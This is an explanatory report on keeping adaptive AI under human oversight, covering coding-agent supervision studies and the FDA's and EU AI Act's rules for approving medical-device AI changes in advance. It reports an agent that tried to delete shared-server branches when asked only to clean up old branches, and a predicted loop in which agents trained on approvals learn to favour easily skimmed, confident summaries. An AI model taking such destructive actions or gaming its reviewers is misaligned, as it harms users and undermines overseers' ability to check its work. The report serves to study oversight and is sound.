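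A map of the whole project can also help a supervisor see what else a change might affect. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a live map of a program's main parts that highlights whatever the agent has just changed. They gave 16 developers three tasks, each building on the one before. Eight developers had the map and a chat window, and eight had only the chat. The two groups scored about the same on the main test of how well they understood the features they had added, with medians of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. Those with the map did better on questions about how the parts fitted together but worse on questions about the code's exact location. They also kept a steady pace, while the others took longer on the later tasks.

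With eight people in each group, most of these differences could be chance. A better view makes checking easier, but all eight developers who had the map still said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. They knew that a set of tests would show whether the program worked, so they had little reason to look further.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, which extends Bainbridge's argument to coding agents. They propose making people think before they can approve. For example, people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the screen also prompts them for reasons, such as what assumption their approval depends on.

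This could have helped in another incident that Anthropic describes. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. If the user had first written "delete my local branches that I have already merged", the mismatch would have been obvious as soon as the command appeared. An automatic check could also have used that sentence to judge what the user had agreed to. Most of the check's misses concerned consent, so this may be as useful as the effect on the user's attention.

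Writing a sentence takes perhaps 20 seconds, which is trivial for four irreversible actions a day. Doing so for 200 routine actions would take more than an hour, and people would soon paste the same words every time. Mitchell and colleagues do not test the proposal, and acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that discourage over-reliance. They recommend combining it with measures that don't depend on the person's judgement at that moment, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and audits of past decisions. They also suggest that people regularly work without the agent to preserve their skills, and that the agent finish a logical unit of work so that the person can review related changes together.

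Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they reply that tired people do not read explanations closely and that no display can remove the pressure to approve quickly. If an employer rewards developers for the amount of code they produce, time spent reading carefully counts against them. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore remove such targets and reward good supervision.

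They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents by treating each approval as a sign of good work. This training can favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approvals would then rise while the quality of review fell. Although this is a prediction rather than a finding, it is a good reason not to use approval rates as a measure of safety.

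Planted errors provide a better measure. An employer could occasionally replace the text of a request with a dangerous command that cannot run, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how often developers stop it. If 20 developers each received five over a month and stopped 14 of the 100, the employer would know that the approvals offered little protection and could send fewer requests or introduce breaks. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge individual workers. Reporting only the team's total would reduce that risk. The employer would also have to plant harmless but unusual commands, since developers who expect a test might start to reject anything unfamiliar.

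## Approving the range of change in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

An organisation can forbid its coding agents to publish company data, then let them work within that limit without approving each step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices that use AI. It can approve a list of future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without asking again. The European Union's AI Act has a related exemption, and it separately requires that people be able to oversee a device in use. Under both systems, experts can judge the range of permitted change once, and the doctor or nurse at the bedside does not have to approve individual adaptations.

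### Three parts of a change plan

The FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after review, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A significant change normally needs a new application, which is a poor fit for software that a manufacturer could improve every few months with new patient data. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A manufacturer does not need a new application for changes that follow its approved plan.

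The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three parts that the FDA's December 2024 version, under the same title, set out:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device must have afterwards. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, and whether they will reach every device or only those at certain hospitals or for certain patients.
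- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the AI model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The 2024 guidance recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face seizure of its products or a court injunction.

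### A patient monitor that gives fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and sounds an alarm when its AI model detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer's first application to sell the software includes a plan to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan limits how far sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, may fall below that of the original device.

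The example leaves the numbers blank. If, say, the original software detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the limit is a drop of 3 percentage points, the manufacturer has to show that the retrained model detects more than 87 per cent, allowing for chance. A model that detects 895 of 1,000 test emergencies passes, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate starts at about 87.6 per cent. One that detects 179 of 200 has the same rate but fails, because the smaller sample widens the interval, which then starts at about 85.3 per cent. A manufacturer with little test data therefore cannot use the whole range that the FDA has approved.

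In the FDA's first scenario, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the limit. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases it. In the second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The new ability might save lives, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again.

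| Result of retraining | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms, and sensitivity within the limit | Release the update under the plan |
| Fewer false alarms, but sensitivity fails the test | Record the failure and keep the old model, unless the cause lies outside the plan |
| A planned improvement, tested by a different standard from the one in the plan | Apply again |
| A new ability to predict instability | Apply again |

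The third row comes from the FDA's example of ventilator software, where the manufacturer could not use the standard of correct answers it had specified. A change can therefore fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tested it, even if the plan lists it.

Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The manufacturer kept each patient's data in only one of the sets used for training and testing, and checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

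### Changes that a device makes by itself

The guidance also covers devices that retrain themselves and install the result without human review. The FDA says only that it will consider plans for such changes, which it regards as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying for authorization. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan under the 2025 guidance is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

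The AI model in the intensive-care software adapts, usually because the manufacturer retrains it. With a single decision, the FDA can approve a whole range of changes, the manufacturer can release one update, and a nurse can act on one alarm or dismiss it. The nurse can see the patient, the alarm and whatever the manufacturer has published about the update. The nurse may have only a minute or two to respond to an alarm, while the FDA has months to review a plan for changes.

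The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, they should describe the change, how they made it, the data behind it and the device's current performance. They should also explain how users will learn of updates, for example through new instructions or a version history. The labelling should not describe changes that have yet to be made, since a nurse might rely on an ability the device does not have. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether users can read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, but does not insist on either.

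### How many devices have a plan

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or about 17 per cent. If both counts are right, 2024 accounted for almost two-thirds of the plans from all three years, so the studies may have counted differently, but both found that most devices had no plan.

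Devices that keep learning in use are rarer still, if there are any. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe marketed AI devices as generally locked, meaning the model stays the same until the manufacturer releases a tested update. Experience so far is therefore mostly with changes that a manufacturer's staff have checked, and it provides little evidence of how well advance approval would control a device that retrained itself.

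Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unidentified. One barrier may be that it is hard to foresee a change in enough detail to test it. The FDA's presenters said in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional, so a manufacturer that cannot predict its next improvement can apply for it later.

### What the EU AI Act requires

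The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override an output and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which is a modest demand because a person can know about this tendency and still over-rely.

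Article 43(4) normally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This exemption resembles an FDA plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the manufacturer must give. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which applies to the same products.

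A manufacturer could therefore satisfy Article 43(4) and still need approval for the change under the medical-device rules. With an FDA plan, the retrained alarm software could go straight to American hospitals once it passed its tests. In Europe, the independent body that certified the device might want to examine the same update. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU law yet has an equivalent of the FDA's plans.

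These duties do not apply to medical devices yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. The amendment does not name the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but it does name the part that contains the manufacturer's duty to have a system assessed. In practice, the exemption should therefore matter for devices only from August 2028.

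The Act will cover a type of device already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore have two similar monitors in 2029, with Article 14 applying only to the newer one. The Act's requirements may also become narrower. De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, describes a mechanism in the provisional agreement on the amendment that can limit them where product law already contains equivalent ones, and names medical devices as an example.

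### Why judge the range and not each change

Clinicians are poorly placed to judge an update. Suppose an intensive-care unit has 100 emergencies a year and an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90 to 88 per cent. The unit would expect 12 missed emergencies instead of 10. Chance alone typically moves the yearly number by about three either way, so even an attentive clinician could not detect the difference. The manufacturer can detect it with several thousand test cases, and the FDA's reviewers can decide beforehand whether fewer false alarms would justify the lower sensitivity.

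Advance approval also means patients spend less time with the worse version. If a new application would take six months, then with an approved plan a hospital gets the improvement six months sooner. In Baum and Laux's terms, advance approval is anticipatory control, since experts set limits before the system acts. The prepared variants in a tractor's safety certificate work the same way.

The drawback is that a few people make a decision with very wide effects. A 3-point limit allows the software to miss up to 30 more emergencies in every 1,000, and the nurses who respond to the alarms don't help choose that limit. The FDA also does not intend to review later whether changes made under a plan were adequate. If the original judgement was wrong, the same mistake can reach every hospital that installs the update.

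### Getting worse within the permitted range

Several small losses can add up. Suppose each update to the alarm software lowers sensitivity by 2 points, and ignore chance. Whether the 3-point limit stops the decline depends on which version the manufacturer uses for comparison:

| Version | Sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
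| First update | 88% | −2, passes | −2, passes |
| Second update | 86% | −2, passes | −4, fails |
| Third update | 84% | −2, passes | −6, fails |

The FDA's example measures the loss relative to the original device, and its guidance recommends testing against both the original and the latest version. Similarly, US law requires another manufacturer seeking clearance by comparison with an existing device to use the version from before any changes under that device's plan.

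An average can also hide harm to a minority of patients. If sensitivity falls from 90 to 70 per cent for one patient in ten and stays the same for the others, the overall figure is 88 per cent, well within the limit. Fibresolve's manufacturer tested subgroups for this reason, and the FDA asks about them. Outsiders often cannot check the results. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 43.5 per cent of the public summaries for the 168 devices from 2024 reported patients' sex and 15.5 per cent reported their race or ethnicity.

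Performance can decline even when the model stays the same, because patients and treatments change. The usual reporting system is unlikely to reveal this, because a gradual decline does not count as an adverse event and nobody has to report it. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, which found the FDA's database insufficient for judging the devices' safety.

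Monitoring software could fill part of this gap. AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues built, checks each retrained model and watches for changes in the patients' data. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AEGIS flags a new version for review by clinicians if it detects less than 66 per cent of cases or falls more than 1.5 percentage points below the original. In a staged test with contaminated training data, a new version detected 70.2 per cent of cases, which was above the fixed threshold but 2.1 points below the original, so AEGIS flagged it for review.

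AEGIS also had to detect when patients' data came from a different hospital. It did so every time with batches of at least 500 patients, and gave no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. Detection was less reliable with smaller batches. An intensive-care unit that admits ten patients a week would need almost a year to reach 500, so a manufacturer would have to combine data from many units or accept slower detection.

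AEGIS cannot detect a change in how patients' readings relate to their risk. If a hospital began treating patients earlier, for example, the same blood pressure might become less dangerous than it was when the model was trained. Only a comparison with patients' later outcomes would show this. The FDA's guidance anticipates monitoring after release, but the agency may not have the powers to oversee it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers.

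### When an improvement makes a nurse's knowledge wrong

Suppose the original software sounds 50 alarms a week, ten of them real. Nurses learn that four in five are false, and some finish what they are doing before they respond. An update then cuts the total to 20, ten of them still real. Half of all alarms are now real, but a nurse who still expects one in five may respond too slowly, so patients may be worse off even though the software has improved and passed every test in the plan.

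Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 74 per cent publicly reported how the manufacturer would tell users about updates. Among those, 70 per cent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and 33 per cent on notices in the device's interface; some used both. So only about a quarter of all the plans mentioned a notice in the interface. A nurse in the middle of a shift is unlikely to read revised instructions, but a line beside the alarm, such as "Since Monday, about half of these alarms are real", would appear when the nurse needed it.

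Hospitals will also have a duty under EU law, because organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people who oversee them are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). One training course cannot meet this duty permanently for an adaptive device. A manufacturer could help by grouping small updates into two releases a year, although patients would wait longer for each improvement.

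### Permitted changes that combine badly

A plan can contain changes that are each safe alone but unsafe together. Suppose the alarm software's plan also allows a new brand of blood-oxygen sensor. Retraining lowers sensitivity by 2 points, and the new sensor lowers it by another 2. Each change is within the 3-point limit, but a hospital with both loses 4 points. The tractor and baler had the same problem with speed and braking, though that case involved two manufacturers.

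Each optional change doubles the number of possible versions of a device, so three changes allow eight versions, including the original, and ten allow 1,024. If devices can adapt to individual hospitals, there may be more versions than anyone can test. This supports the FDA's advice to include only a few changes in each plan.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative effect of all the changes and, where applicable, to test them together as well as separately. A manufacturer that updates every device at once can test each version just before release, so it only has to test the combinations of changes that it sells. A device that adapts by itself at each hospital has no central release before which to test. It would need to run the test on site and return to its previous version if the new one failed, as Trapp suggested for machines that carry their own safety case.

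### Does legally required oversight work?

Article 14 does not apply to medical devices until 2028, so hospitals cannot yet provide evidence about it. Evidence from other fields is discouraging. Testers who had to approve a coding agent's commands stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, and a legal duty to oversee would not by itself have made them more attentive. Clinicians have more training and a patient in front of them, so their failure rate may be quite different.

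The right to override also protects against only some errors. A nurse can check the patient and dismiss a false alarm, but if the software misses an emergency, there is no alarm to override and the nurse has to notice the problem unaided. Testing sensitivity in advance is therefore most valuable for catching missed emergencies, which a person at the bedside is least able to correct. Stopping the software is at least simple in the FDA's example, because the patient monitor that supplies its signals is separate and can keep running.

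A manufacturer could document compliance with Article 14 by providing clear instructions, training and a stop button, without showing that anyone detects errors. It could test this with recorded cases in a training room. Suppose nurses see 20 patients on a simulated monitor, and the software misses five emergencies. If the nurses notice four of the five before an update but only two afterwards, they may have started to rely on the better alarms. The manufacturer could include such a test in its change plan and hold back any update that failed it. The experts would then approve a range of change in how well people supervise the device, as well as in how well the software performs.
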